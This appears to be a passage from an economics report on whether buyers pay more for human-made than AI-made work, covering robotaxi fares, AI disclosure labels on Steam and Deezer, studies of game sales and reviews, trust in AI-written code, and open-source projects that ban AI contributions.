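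This penalty is far larger than the drop in ratings that Raj and colleagues found for AI writing. But these customers had not asked to be called about a loan, so they had less reason to stay on the line than someone waiting for help with a refund. The experiment also predates modern AI systems, so customers may have had little reason to expect a competent conversation. It measured sales, not whether customers would pay more to speak to a person.

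### Robotaxis

Taxi passengers mostly want to get somewhere. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sells driverless rides in San Francisco, where customers can compare its fares with those of human drivers on Uber and Lyft.

For a long time Waymo charged more than ride services with human drivers, although it would have had to charge less if passengers valued the driver. Obi, an app that compares fares, collected nearly 90,000 ride offers in San Francisco in March and April 2025, and a second set around the end of that year.

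| Average fare in San Francisco | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 |

In San Francisco in spring 2025, a Waymo ride cost about $5 more than an Uber ride on average. Even so, the data company YipitData estimated that Waymo took 27 percent of ride-hailing bookings in the part of the city where it operated, up from nothing in August 2023. Those passengers generally paid more for a ride without a human driver, so their human-made premium was negative.

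The $5 fare difference overstates what passengers paid to avoid a driver. Many people tip Uber drivers, and a 15 percent tip on the average fare would cut the difference to about $2.50. Waymo's cars were also newer and more alike than the cars that drivers supply, and some passengers were tourists trying something new. Others may have thought Waymo's cars were safer, which is a preference for the machine based on quality.

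Waymo also had few cars, so it could charge high fares and still fill them with the keenest customers. The average passenger may have been willing to pay much less. By late 2025, the gap between its fares and Uber's had fallen to about $2.20, and to fill a larger fleet Waymo will have to attract people who care more about price. Tesla was already offering much cheaper rides in the area, though with an employee in the car. Waymo won a quarter of the market before it tried to be the cheaper option, so the danger to drivers is greater than its early fares suggest.

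### When people would rather not have a person

Some passengers like having a car to themselves, with no need to make conversation or wonder what a driver thinks of them. The wish to avoid other people is old. Michaud quotes a 1737 letter in which the Duchess of Marlborough said she would rather own a machine that played eight tunes than go to "an Italian opera, or an assembly."

People have a stronger reason to prefer a machine when they are embarrassed. In 2023, Jana Holthöwer and Jenny van Doorn reported five experiments on situations such as getting medicine for a sexually transmitted disease. Participants preferred a robot for embarrassing purchases and felt it would judge them less than a person would. The robot's advantage shrank when it looked very human, which supports the idea that people wanted to avoid being judged.

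The same relief can make people more open. In a 2014 study, Gale Lucas and colleagues had 239 people answer personal questions from an interviewer on a screen. The researchers told some that a computer controlled the interviewer and others that a person did. Those who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid of revealing things about themselves and showed their sadness more openly.

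These studies did not test whether participants would pay more for the machine, so they don't show how much privacy is worth to buyers. They do complicate the prediction that caring work will stay human because patients value a person's presence. A patient may want a nurse's company after an operation but prefer a machine when describing a drinking problem. Privacy could also matter to a manager who would rather ask an AI than a colleague a basic question about her company's software.

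## Markets that label AI use: music, books and video games

People who stream a song, download a novel or buy a video game usually cannot tell whether a person made it, so they must rely on the seller to tell them. Sellers in all three markets now label some products as human-made or AI-made. Labeled games offer the most evidence about sales, because thousands of them compete in one store.

### Why a premium needs proof

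Economists use the term "credence attribute" for a feature that buyers cannot check even after purchase. Human origin is often one, because a reader who finishes a novel can tell whether it was dull but not necessarily whether a person wrote it. Poor AI work sometimes contains obvious errors, such as a painted hand with six fingers, so human origin is hardest to check when the AI's work is good.

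Sellers can fake a feature that buyers cannot check. Suppose readers would pay $15 for a novel they knew a person had written and $10 for an AI's novel, and a human author needs $12 a copy to keep writing. If anyone can print "written by a human" on a cover, publishers of AI novels will print it too, and readers will have to guess. If half of the books with the claim are genuine, a copy is worth $12.50 to a reader, just enough to keep the human author writing. If only 30 percent are genuine, it is worth $11.50, and human authors start to quit. The genuine share then falls further, and the price sinks toward $10. The premium disappears even though every reader would still pay it for a book they could trust. The economist George Akerlof described this kind of collapse in 1970, using the example of used cars.

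A label prevents the collapse only if sellers expect to lose more money by lying than they gain. In the example, a false claim adds $5 to the price of each copy, or $5,000 on 1,000 copies. If one liar in ten gets caught, the penalty has to exceed $50,000 to make lying unprofitable on average.

### Who checks the labels

Book labels rely mostly on the author's word. The Authors Guild, the largest US organization of professional writers, launched a certification mark called Human Authored in 2025. An author registers a book, states that a person wrote it and signs a license to use the mark. Minor help from AI, such as spelling correction, is allowed. The Guild can act against an author who breaks the license, but only after someone discovers the false claim.

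The music streaming service Deezer runs its own detection software and tags the tracks that the software identifies as fully AI-generated, so it does not rely on uploaders to be honest. A song with a human singer and an AI-written melody can go untagged.

Valve requires developers to declare their use of AI in games sold on Steam, its online store and the main one for PC games. In November 2026 Valve said that its reviewers check before release whether a game has properly disclosed AI use, according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026). Reviewers can compare the game with the developer's answers, but they cannot always tell how a picture was made. When the rule was new, PC Gamer's *Of course Steam said 'yes' to generative AI in games* assumed that most developers would be honest, if only because they feared being found out later.

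### AI music on Deezer

Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to its October 2026 announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. On peak days these tracks make up more than half of all uploads, but they account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams. The low share of streams may mean that listeners are rejecting AI music.

Deezer's figures cannot show that listeners are turning down AI music, because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and listeners cannot turn down songs they never come across. New uploads also compete with decades of famous recordings, and most new songs by unknown musicians attract few listeners too. A fair comparison would set AI tracks against those songs, with both recommended equally often.

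Up to 85 percent of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, which usually means that software played the tracks to collect royalties. If AI tracks had 2 percent of all streams and 85 percent of those were fraudulent, genuine plays of AI tracks would make up only 0.3 percent of all streams. Interest in AI music may therefore be even lower than the 2 percent share suggests, but the recommendation policy still makes it impossible to tell why interest is low.

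The figures also don't measure a price premium, because subscribers pay the same monthly fee whether they play human or AI music. The new filter could provide better evidence, since subscribers who turn off AI music without having heard it would show that they care about its origin, or at least that they expect it to be worse.

### Steam's disclosure rule

Since January 2024, developers who submit a game to Steam have had to describe any content they made with AI tools and any content AI generates while the game runs. Valve shows much of each description on the game's store page.

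Valve narrowed the wording of Steam's AI disclosure policy in January 2026. Developers must disclose AI content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players," according to GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact*. This covers artwork, sound, story text and translations, as well as marketing material. The policy doesn't cover tools that only make development more efficient, such as code helpers, so a studio can use AI for programming without telling buyers.

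*AI Disclosures*, a count by the game-discovery site We Love It, covers 18,364 released games that disclose AI use. About 66 percent of them mention two-dimensional images, 17 percent music and 14 percent code. A game can appear in several categories.

The share of new Steam releases with an AI disclosure label rose from 1.7 percent in January 2024 to 49.9 percent in October 2026, according to CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026). In November, about 53 percent of new games had one (2,790 of a record 5,253), according to Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026).

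Tim Sweeney, whose company Epic Games runs a rival store, argues that the label makes no sense because AI will be involved in nearly all future games. He also says it makes success much harder for developers. These objections conflict, since a label on every game would put none of them at a disadvantage. About half of new games still don't carry the label, so buyers can use it to choose.

However, buyers cannot treat an unlabeled game as human-made. It may still contain AI, and its developer can add a disclosure after release, according to GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures*. The label also covers anything from a single AI-made painting to a game in which AI generates the story during play.

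### What disclosure seems to cost a game

In *AI in Games*, Ross Burton (2025), who heads product and data at the games research company Game Oracle, tried to estimate how using AI affects a game's sales. Steam does not publish sales, so he used reviews, which people in the industry commonly treat as closely related to sales. He estimated how many more or fewer reviews a game gets because its developer used AI, counting reviews from the first month after release, when most sales happen.

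Burton analyzed 9,879 paid games released between January and October 2025, after removing spam. Of these, 17.9 percent disclosed AI use, compared with about 21 percent of all games released that year. Notebookcheck's *Study suggests AI is hurting video game sales* gives the basic results.

| | AI disclosed | No AI disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Average reviews in the first month | 4 | 7 |
| Games with no reviews | 19.8% | 15.2% |
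| Average rating, games with at least 100 reviews | 84.6% | 88.3% |

The averages of four and seven are probably medians, since a few hits with thousands of reviews would push a mean much higher. When Burton compared games with similar developer experience, publisher support, genre and release date, those that disclosed AI had about 53 percent fewer reviews.

Burton found no penalty for weak games and the largest penalty for developers with a good record. Tech4Gamers' *AI Use In Games Leads To 40-60% Drop In Sales, Study Reveals* quotes an estimated 40 to 60 percent drop in sales for "good" studios. An established studio has fans to disappoint, while a game that would have had only three reviews has few to lose. But the figures are hard to reconcile, because if weak games lose nothing, the average loss across all games should be well below the loss for good studios, and the two are about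 the same.

Even if the 53 percent is accurate, it combines the effect of the label with any effect of AI on the game's quality. Burton asked what happens when a developer uses AI, which may make the art or the voices worse. Players who left because the characters looked odd would be reacting to quality, and might have left without reading any label. In Raj and colleagues' experiments, which changed only the label, ratings fell by about 6 percent.

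### How weak games could produce the same gap

Games made with AI could also sell badly because of who makes them. In an invented example with 1,000 games, players do not care about AI at all. Developers who can afford an artist make better-known games and seldom use AI, while developers who cannot afford one use it more often.

| | Reviews per game | Games using AI | Games not using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
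| Developer can afford an artist | 20 | 20 | 180 |
| Developer cannot | 4 | 240 | 560 |
| Average reviews per game | | 5.2 | 7.9 |

The AI games have about a third fewer reviews, even though AI made no difference to any game. The gap would disappear if a researcher could compare well-funded games only with each other. Burton could not observe budgets, marketing or polish, and controls for publisher and experience only partly account for them.

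Some of the evidence counts against this explanation. If weaker developers used AI more, controlling for experience and publisher support should have narrowed the gap, but it widened from about 43 percent (four reviews against seven) to 53 percent. The comparison is rough because the two percentages may come from different kinds of average.

Burton also calculated how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain the result. According to PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*, it would have to make developers' odds of using AI 2.7 times as high and also cut reviews by 22 percent. A tight budget could plausibly do both. But a factor that cuts reviews by 22 percent cannot produce a gap larger than that, even if every AI game had it and no other game did, so Burton's threshold may be the point at which the gap stops being statistically distinguishable from zero. To explain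 the whole gap, the factor would have to cut reviews by more than half. That is a much larger effect, though a shortage of money for both art and advertising might produce it.

Digital Citizen's *Steam Games That Disclose AI Use May Sell Far Less* adds that many players may never read the disclosure before buying. If so, the label cannot have put them off. Kano (2026) raises a similar doubt about a report that estimates sales from reviews, in *Steamでは「AI使用開示作品」の売上が低い傾向あり* on the Japanese games site AUTOMATON. In the headline, Kano asks whether disclosure is to blame or whether these games would have sold poorly anyway.

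### A census of releases

*Three years of AI on Steam*, by the pseudonymous writer fragwyz, is a larger count with fewer controls. It covers all 53,597 games released on Steam between July 2023 and July 2026. Fragwyz estimated each game's revenue by assuming 30 copies sold per review and multiplying by the list price. A $10 game with 100 reviews would have sold 3,000 copies and brought in $30,000, before discounts and Steam's 30 percent cut. The estimates are only roughly right for any single game.

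The method assumes that buyers of AI games are as likely to write reviews as other buyers, which may not be true. If angry players wrote one review for every 20 copies instead of every 30, an AI game with 100 reviews would have sold 2,000 copies, not 3,000, and the gap in sales would be wider than the gap in reviews. If players returned AI games quickly without comment, reviews would be rarer and the gap in reviews would overstate the gap in sales. Burton's analysis depends on the same assumption.

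The top 1 percent of games on Steam took about 94 percent of the estimated revenue. About 28 percent of games had no reviews at all, and the median game with at least one review made about $300. The two biggest AI games often bring in half or more of all revenue from AI games, so AI games' share of sales swings from quarter to quarter.

fragwyz compared AI games with other games released in the same month and found that AI games were about 55 percent as likely to reach 100 reviews. The ratio did not improve in two years, although AI tools did. The comparison did not control for budget or experience, so the gap could reflect weaker developers rather than the use of AI. The developers' AI disclosures offer some support for this explanation. Among 400 AI games that flopped, the median disclosure was 13 words long, and 72 percent mentioned AI images. Among 138 successful ones, the median was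 22 words, and developers were three times as likely to mention voices or translation. Developers who wrote a single line about AI pictures may have put equally little effort into the rest of the game.

Late disclosure is another problem, and it affects Burton's estimate too. Among AI games with significant revenue, 22 percent added the label after release, many of them around the time Valve rewrote the rule in January 2026. Burton published his analysis a month earlier. If some successful AI games from 2025 had not yet disclosed, he would have counted them as games without AI, making the penalty look larger than it was.

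### What players write

Players who object to AI will probably say so in their reviews. For *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, Bazzaz and Cooper (2026) collected 508,192 English-language Steam reviews. About a third were of games that disclosed AI. The rest were of games with procedural generation, an older technique in which designer-written rules produce content such as random dungeons. Bazzaz and Cooper used it as an example of an automated technique that the market had accepted, since players have come to like it.

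Reviewers recommended the AI games much less often, but the gap depended on the kind of game and review.

| Reviews recommending the game | Procedural generation | Disclosed AI |
|---|---|---|
| All reviews | 86.3% | 68.4% |
| Paid games | 86.9% | 78.9% |
| Free games | 83.1% | 50.1% |
| Unfinished games on early sale | 85.8% | 77.8% |
| Full releases | 86.8% | 65.7% |
| Reviewers who had played for at least two hours | 91.0% | 79.5% |

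For paid games, which matter most for a premium, the gap was 8 percentage points instead of 18. When Bazzaz and Cooper controlled for price, early sale and playing time together, the odds of a recommendation were still 37 percent lower for AI games. That would correspond to a recommendation rate of about 81 percent, compared with 86.9 percent for paid procedural games. The large gap among free games is less certain, because AI games did slightly better in Steam's free-to-play genre.

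They did not control for the games' quality or budget. The comparison group is also unusual, because procedural games attract devoted players. These games cost more on average ($14.70 against $10.23 for paid titles), and their median reviewer had played for about six hours, compared with two and a half for AI games. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the kind of game rather than how it was made. When Burton compared AI games with ordinary games, the difference in ratings was about four points. Madanamootoo and Alla (2026), in *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*, found no notable difference. In their subsample, the median AI game had 85.9 percent positive reviews, which is typical for Steam. Madanamootoo has an interest in that result because he co-founded a company that sells AI tools for game production.

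Only 4.7 percent of the reviews of AI games mentioned AI. About half of these recommended the game, but removing them would raise the overall recommendation rate only from 68.4 to about 69.3 percent. Open complaints about AI therefore account for about one point of the 18-point gap. The other reviewers may have disliked the results of AI without naming it, or the games may have been worse. Players who refuse to buy AI games would not appear in this data because they leave no reviews.

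Bazzaz and two other coders read 600 reviews that discussed AI, deliberately including more negative ones. Many complained about quality, such as distorted anatomy, robotic voices and translations that nobody had proofread. Others objected to the use of AI itself, including one who wrote, "If you can't pay artists you don't deserve my support." Some praised a game but still refused to recommend it, and many said they would accept worse art if a person had made it. The coders found it hard to separate the two motives and disagreed about whether the phrase "AI slop" by itself was a judgment of quality or of principle. Some players also accused developers of using more AI than they had admitted, so players do some of the checking that Valve's reviewers miss.

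Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, looked for the same complaints by counting words in negative reviews of 70 games with the AI label and 19 without it. The unlabeled games came from the same popular categories and had between 30 and 5,000 reviews each. Words linked to criticism of AI appeared at a rate of 22.3 percent for labeled games and 17.2 percent for the others. The uncertainty range for this difference of about five points runs from −3 to 13 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

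The rate was so high for games without a label because the word list included "lazy," "soulless" and "sloppy," which players also use about bad games made by people. If AI games are worse on average, their reviews will contain more of these words even if no one objects to AI. Wiesinger and colleagues did not control for quality and describe the result only as an association.

### Why half of developers disclose anyway

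Even if disclosure halves a game's sales, many developers save more by using AI than they lose, which may explain why half of new games carry the label. Suppose a $10 game would sell 3,000 copies without AI. After Steam's 30 percent cut, the developer would receive $21,000. A 53 percent drop in sales would reduce that by about $11,100, so a developer who saved $15,000 by not hiring an artist would come out ahead. If the game would have sold 30,000 copies, the developer would lose about $111,000 to save the same $15,000. The median game with any reviews earns about $300, so its developer would lose only about $160.

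This is the break-even rule from the seller's side, and it suggests that artists' work is safest at studios that expect a hit. Those studios could still account for most of the spending on games, since a small number of games earn nearly all the money on Steam. But some very successful games have used AI. PC Gamer names The Finals, which used it extensively, and Crimson Desert, which sold millions of copies after using AI-made placeholder art.

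The calculation also depends on how much of the 53 percent comes from poor quality. Better image and voice generators would win back the players who left because of strange hands and robotic speech, and more studios would then profit from working without artists.

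## Software: what buyers can see and what they pay for

Steam's AI label does not cover coding tools, so it cannot tell players whether a person wrote a game's code. Most other software carries no such label. Someone who buys an accounting program installs it or logs in to a website, and never sees the code. Her copy is identical to everyone else's, and she buys it to do her accounts. Granulo and colleagues found that people care less about human work when they buy something for a practical purpose, so a premium for human-written code seems unlikely.

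But a program also has a design, which covers what it does, how it looks and how it feels to use. Many programs also come with service, such as advice before purchase, staff training and help when something breaks. Buyers can see both, so a human-made premium could attach to either, even if buyers don't care who wrote the code.

### Which motives reach a program

The motives that make people pay more for handmade or exclusive goods apply unevenly to these three parts of a program.

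| Motive | Code | Design | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | No, because nobody sees it | Seldom, because every customer has the same screens | Sometimes, if a client can mention a famous firm |
| Exclusivity | Only in custom systems, whoever writes them | Only in custom systems | Yes, because a sought-after engineer has few hours to sell |
| Love | Hard to perceive | Possible in games and small apps | Possible when customers know the maker |
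| Uniqueness | No, because copies are exact | Possible, though an AI can also vary a design | Yes, when the help fits one client |
| Identity | Mostly among programmers | Games and creative tools | Seldom |
| Visible effort | Only for people who can read code | Partly, through polish | Yes, because the client sees the hours |

A software developer's contact with his customers may lead them to conclude that he loves his work, much as buyers of handmade mugs conclude that the potter does. For example, the developer of a small note-taking app may answer emails himself and post about his plans for the next version. If he kept writing the emails but let an AI write the code, his customers might never notice.

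Open-source projects publish their code for anyone to read and change, usually with a record of every past change. A programmer can see the effort in the code and tell from the record how long somebody struggled with a problem. Most users cannot read the code, and they usually pay nothing for the program.

### Experiments on digital products

No published experiment seems to have compared what people will pay for the same program when they believe a person wrote its code and when they believe an AI did. The closest experiments concern other digital goods or the design of a program.

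Rix, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *The Algorithm Discount*, studied why people value digital products less when an algorithm made them. They mention software as an example, but they tested digital news. They interviewed 41 people and then ran a conjoint study in which 421 respondents chose among competing news offers. The size of the discount depended on how much love and effort respondents thought had gone into the product, how curious they were about algorithm-made products, and the type of article.

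These results are hard to apply to software. People reading the news see the journalist's or algorithm's sentences and can imagine someone choosing each word, whereas software users see only what the code does. Curiosity probably makes AI products more appealing while they are new, and this effect may fade as they become ordinary. The respondents also made hypothetical choices, which tend to exaggerate what people would pay.

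The product's purpose matters too. *Are You Willing to Pay for Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Products?* (Sikhondze, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports randomized experiments on a functional product, a creative one and a hybrid of the two. Telling people that a person had made the product had no effect for the functional product, which agrees with the weak preference that Granulo and colleagues found for eyeglass lenses. More surprisingly, it also had no effect for the highly creative product. People's desire for the thing itself, which the researchers call psychological value, did play an important part for creative products such as wall art. Most business software is closer to the functional product, but one functional product is a small sample of what companies buy.

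Conlon and Schwardmann came closest to pricing software, in their market for small computer games. An AI coding agent wrote the code for every game, so buyers were pricing human design, not human programming. In the first of three studies, buyers bid an average of 47 cents for about a minute with a game that an AI had designed and 37 cents for one that a person had designed. The second study recruited 180 people who worked in creative jobs, 51 of them in the game industry. Buyers in the third study still bid 0.16 standard deviations less for the professionals' games than for the AI's.

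Knowing who designed each game made almost no difference to buyers' bids. Across the studies, buyers who did not know bid 6.8 cents more for the AI's games, and buyers who knew bid 6.0 cents more. That 0.8-cent difference is about what chance would produce. The buyers had noticed the labels, since they recalled the right one for 93 percent of the games. Some also knew that their money would go to the human designer, and this did not raise their bids either.

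The AI was at a disadvantage because it could not play its own game and improve it, while the human designers had three rounds of changes. Before they saw the AI's idea, amateur designers predicted that buyers would pay 9 cents more for their games than for the AI's, and professionals predicted 17 cents more. A software company that counts on its designers' taste to justify a higher price could be making the same mistake.

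The stakes were small, and buyers spent only about a minute on each game. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that buyers might prefer human work more if they got to know a particular producer, which their anonymous market did not allow. This fits the table above, where the motives for paying more are strongest for services, but it would not help a company whose customers never meet its programmers.

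### What app users believe

Many app users have mistaken beliefs about how companies make apps. Legit Security's *Survey Reveals Consumer Sentiment on AI-Created Apps* reports that 78 percent of 1,000 consumers believed developers directly write at least half of the code in a typical mobile app. In another survey by the company, 96 percent of 400 security professionals and developers said their employers use generative AI to build or deliver software. Legit Security sells tools that protect software against attack, so it profits when people worry about AI code.

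A quarter of consumers said they would lose trust in their favorite app if they learned that it used AI-written code, while 51 percent said it would make no difference. Among the youngest adults, 34 percent said they would trust the app more. A minority might therefore pay more for human-written software, but the company did not ask what anyone would pay, and people who lose some trust in an app may still keep it.

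Reactions were stronger when the question mentioned harm. If AI-written code had caused a security flaw in an app they used, 26 percent of respondents said they would try to avoid all apps with AI-written code, and another 33 percent said they would be more cautious. This is a preference about quality, because respondents were reacting to the flaw. Customers would find it hard to act on, since app stores do not generally disclose who wrote the code.

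When asked what makes an app seem secure, 53 percent of respondents named its presence in an official app store, 46 percent its privacy policy and 45 percent a well-known brand. A company can have all three whether people or AI write its code. If users judge software by the company behind it, the company can switch to AI without losing the signs they look for.

### Programmers who read the code

Professional code reviewers are most likely to notice who wrote a program, because they read it line by line. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, a proposed set of edits, and a colleague or the project's maintainer reads it and decides whether to accept it. Reviewers are not customers, but their distrust of machine-written code could show which kinds of human work are worth paying for.

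Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 reviewers in 31 countries and asked the same questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI. About 65 percent had less initial trust in the AI's changes, 24 percent trusted both equally, and 11 percent trusted the AI's more. Fifty-three percent had high or very high trust in human changes, compared with 16 percent for AI changes.

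Reviewers also reported being stricter with AI-written code. If they could not verify part of a change in time, 44 percent would block an AI's change until somebody resolved the doubt, compared with 19 percent for a person's change. About 11 percent said they sometimes rewrite part of a person's complicated logic to check it, and 21 percent do so for an AI's. The low price of AI-written code does not include this extra checking.

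Their reasons were mostly about quality. Of the 158 respondents who found AI changes harder to approve, 41 percent said the AI lacks knowledge of the wider project, such as its business rules or earlier technical decisions. Another 29 percent said the code looks right when it is wrong, and 27 percent complained of needless complexity or duplication. About 30 percent said they could not find a person who understood the code and could answer for it.

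Wanting someone to be accountable for software is different from preferring human-written code, because a person can take responsibility for code that an AI wrote. When reviewers chose what affects their trust in AI changes, 58 percent picked the expertise of the person who had instructed the AI, and 32 percent picked the reputation of the AI tool. They wanted a competent person in charge, but did not necessarily want that person to write the code.

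A survey about AI code in general cannot separate the effect of the label from reviewers' experience of bad AI code. To isolate the label's effect, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels for whether the author had used AI and whether the author was a junior or senior engineer. The AI label lowered ratings of the author's competence by 0.03 standard deviations, which is too little to distinguish from zero. The junior label lowered them by 0.18.

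Microsoft is an unusual place to look for a bias against AI because 97.8 percent of the engineers already used AI to write code. The label also said only that the author had used AI, and some engineers may have missed it. Butler and colleagues compare their result with a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9 percent less competent. That penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves.

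Other label experiments on code have had mixed results, as have those on stories and pictures. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision with a human or an AI label. The label had no detectable effect. In an older experiment by Huang and colleagues, 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the label named a machine, which was an automated repair tool from before modern AI.

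The two kinds of evidence are consistent if reviewers distrust AI code because they have seen a lot of poor AI code, but judge a particular piece on its merits when they review it. A result from Rahman and colleagues' survey complicates this explanation. Reviewers who had seen more AI changes trusted them only slightly more, and the relationship was weak enough to be doubtful. Familiarity alone may therefore not remove the distrust if the AI code reviewers see is mediocre.

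### Bugs, security and late-2026 limits

Whether AI code deserves this distrust depends on the tool and who uses it. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 159 developers, most of them freelancers, built part of a website where users could register, log in and save links. One group worked without AI, a second used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. Two researchers then checked each submission for five common weaknesses, including careless password storage.

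The three groups wrote about equally secure code, while developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code regardless of group. A buyer worried about security would therefore do better to ask about the programmer's experience than about AI use. However, with 53 people in each group, the researchers could reliably detect only medium or larger differences between the tools.

Jost and colleagues also review earlier studies, which had mixed results. Pearce and colleagues found weaknesses in about 40 percent of 1,689 programs written by GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security tasks, and those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one. But Sandoval and colleagues found that students with an AI assistant made security errors at a rate at most 10 percent higher than students without one, and Asare and colleagues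 found that Copilot's users did better on a harder problem. All of these tools are far behind the models of late 2026, so the 40 percent figure is a poor guide to what a buyer would get now.

More recent tests cover work in general, but they suggest where people still have an advantage. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart 2026) reported that the research organization Epoch AI had given six AI models 11 of its own work tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch applied the standards it uses for its staff. The two leading models scored 65 percent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

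Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. These were not programming tasks, but a software designer who has to decide what a client needs faces similar demands.

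Programming ability varies between models that are otherwise close. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) tested new models on a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including finance, chip design and software engineering. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. In late 2026, a client could reasonably have paid extra for people who would catch such a model's mistakes.

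### Why a quality premium shrinks

A premium based on quality lasts only as long as the difference in quality. Suppose a clinic would pay $100,000 for a booking system written by people and $70,000 for the same system written by an AI, because it expects the AI's version to cost $30,000 more in faults and repairs. The premium is $30,000. If a better AI reduces those extra costs to $3,000, the premium falls to $3,000, even though the clinic's attitude toward human and AI work hasn't changed. If the two versions were equally good, any remaining premium would have to come from a preference for human-made software, and the experiments give little reason to expect a strong one.

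The premium for human-written software may shrink more slowly than the number of faults in AI code. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, so buyers cannot easily tell whether AI code has become as safe as human code. Until they are convinced, they may keep paying for human work out of caution. But sellers can reassure them more cheaply than by hiring more programmers. They can offer an independent security test, or promise to repair any fault at their own expense, which would be costly if their code were bad.

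### Open-source projects that refuse AI code

A minority of open-source projects refuse all AI-written code, which looks like the strongest preference for human programming anywhere. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, analyzed the AI policies of 281 open-source projects and organizations. Most came from the 2,000 most popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, only 245 of which had any policy on AI. Of the policies analyzed, about 83 percent permitted or encouraged AI-written code and 15 percent forbade it.

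The policies that allowed AI usually set conditions. Two-thirds of the policies required a person to review, understand or test the code, and almost half required contributors to disclose their use of AI. The share of policies that forbid AI does not seem to be growing. In the team's earlier, smaller study, 78 percent of the policies were permissive.

Projects that refuse AI code mostly say that it takes too much of their time. *You can contribute if you...* (Robles and German, 2026) collects the reasons that 42 such projects gave. Thirty-four complained of the burden on maintainers, the people who review and look after the code, often as volunteers. Thirty-three mentioned poor quality, and 24 mentioned the risk of infringing copyright. The sample came partly from a list of policies that includes many bans, so the reasons are more informative than the number of projects.

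The complaint about time arises because AI has cut the work of writing a change to a few minutes but has not cut the work of reviewing it by as much. Writing a plausible change used to take hours, which discouraged people who were not serious and gave maintainers some evidence that a newcomer was. According to the policy of Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, AI tools have removed this "natural effort-based backpressure." Maintainers value effort as evidence of seriousness, whereas buyers of handmade goods may value it for its own sake.

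Several projects that accept AI-written code are stricter about AI-written text. NumPy and SciPy, two widely used mathematical libraries, allow disclosed AI code but prohibit bug reports written by AI. Robles and German explain that tests can often show whether code works, while a maintainer may spend hours trying to reproduce a bug that never existed. These policies suggest that the maintainers don't object mainly to AI authorship itself.

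Better AI would reduce complaints about quality and could help maintainers review code, but it would not remove the copyright problem. Developers at Asahi Linux, which adapts the Linux operating system to Apple's computers, worry that AI models may have learned from confidential Apple material. They could not rule that out even if the AI's code were perfect.

Fourteen of the 42 projects said that contributing is how programmers learn. Zig, a programming language, gives this reason for its ban. Its team reviews beginners' work partly to train future colleagues, and correcting an AI's work doesn't train anyone. This reason would hold even if the AI wrote better code than the beginners, as long as Zig wanted people to run the project.

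Eight projects gave ethical reasons. postmarketOS, an operating system for phones, objects to the energy and water that AI consumes and to the treatment of the workers who help train it. The maintainer of XScreenSaver, a collection of animated screen savers, says, "If you didn't bother writing it, I'm not going to bother reading it." He describes the project as art made by humans for humans. His view is a preference for human origin, and screen savers are one of the few kinds of software that people use mainly to look at.

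These projects give their software away, so their refusals have no price attached. Their maintainers also choose on behalf of users, who may care only that the program works. No one appears to have measured whether users or donors favor projects that refuse AI code. A commercial customer might share the worry about copyright, but a supplier could address it by promising to cover any legal costs.

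### Spreading the cost over buyers

A premium for human programming might be small and still be large enough, because a seller can copy a program at almost no cost. A potter has to spend extra hours on every handmade mug, so the cost gap is the same for the thousandth mug as for the first. A software company pays its programmers once and divides the expense among all its customers:

extra cost per buyer = (cost of human development − cost of AI development) ÷ number of buyers

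Suppose five programmers, paid $150,000 each, can write a program in a year for $750,000. One programmer directing AI agents could produce it for $150,000, including AI fees. The human version costs $600,000 more. The table, which uses invented prices, divides this sum among the buyers of three products.

| Product | Buyers | Price of AI-written version | Extra cost per buyer | Extra cost as share of price |
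|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 1,000,000 | $20 | $0.60 | 3% |
| App | 10,000 | $40 | $60 | 150% |
| Custom system | 1 | $150,000 | $600,000 | 400% |

With the same team of programmers, each of the game's buyers would pay only 60 cents more, so even a slight preference for human work could cover the difference. But each app user would have to pay $100 instead of $40, a premium of 150 percent. Almost none of the premiums in the experiments on mugs, books and pictures came near that.

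The figure for the game is a best case. If it sells through Steam, the store keeps 30 percent, so the price has to rise by 86 cents to bring in 60. Large games also cost far more to write. If human programming added $30 million to the cost, each of a million buyers would have to pay $30 more. The figure also applies only if every buyer pays the extra. If the studio sold two versions and only one buyer in ten chose the human-written one, those 100,000 people would each have to pay $6 extra, or 30 percent.

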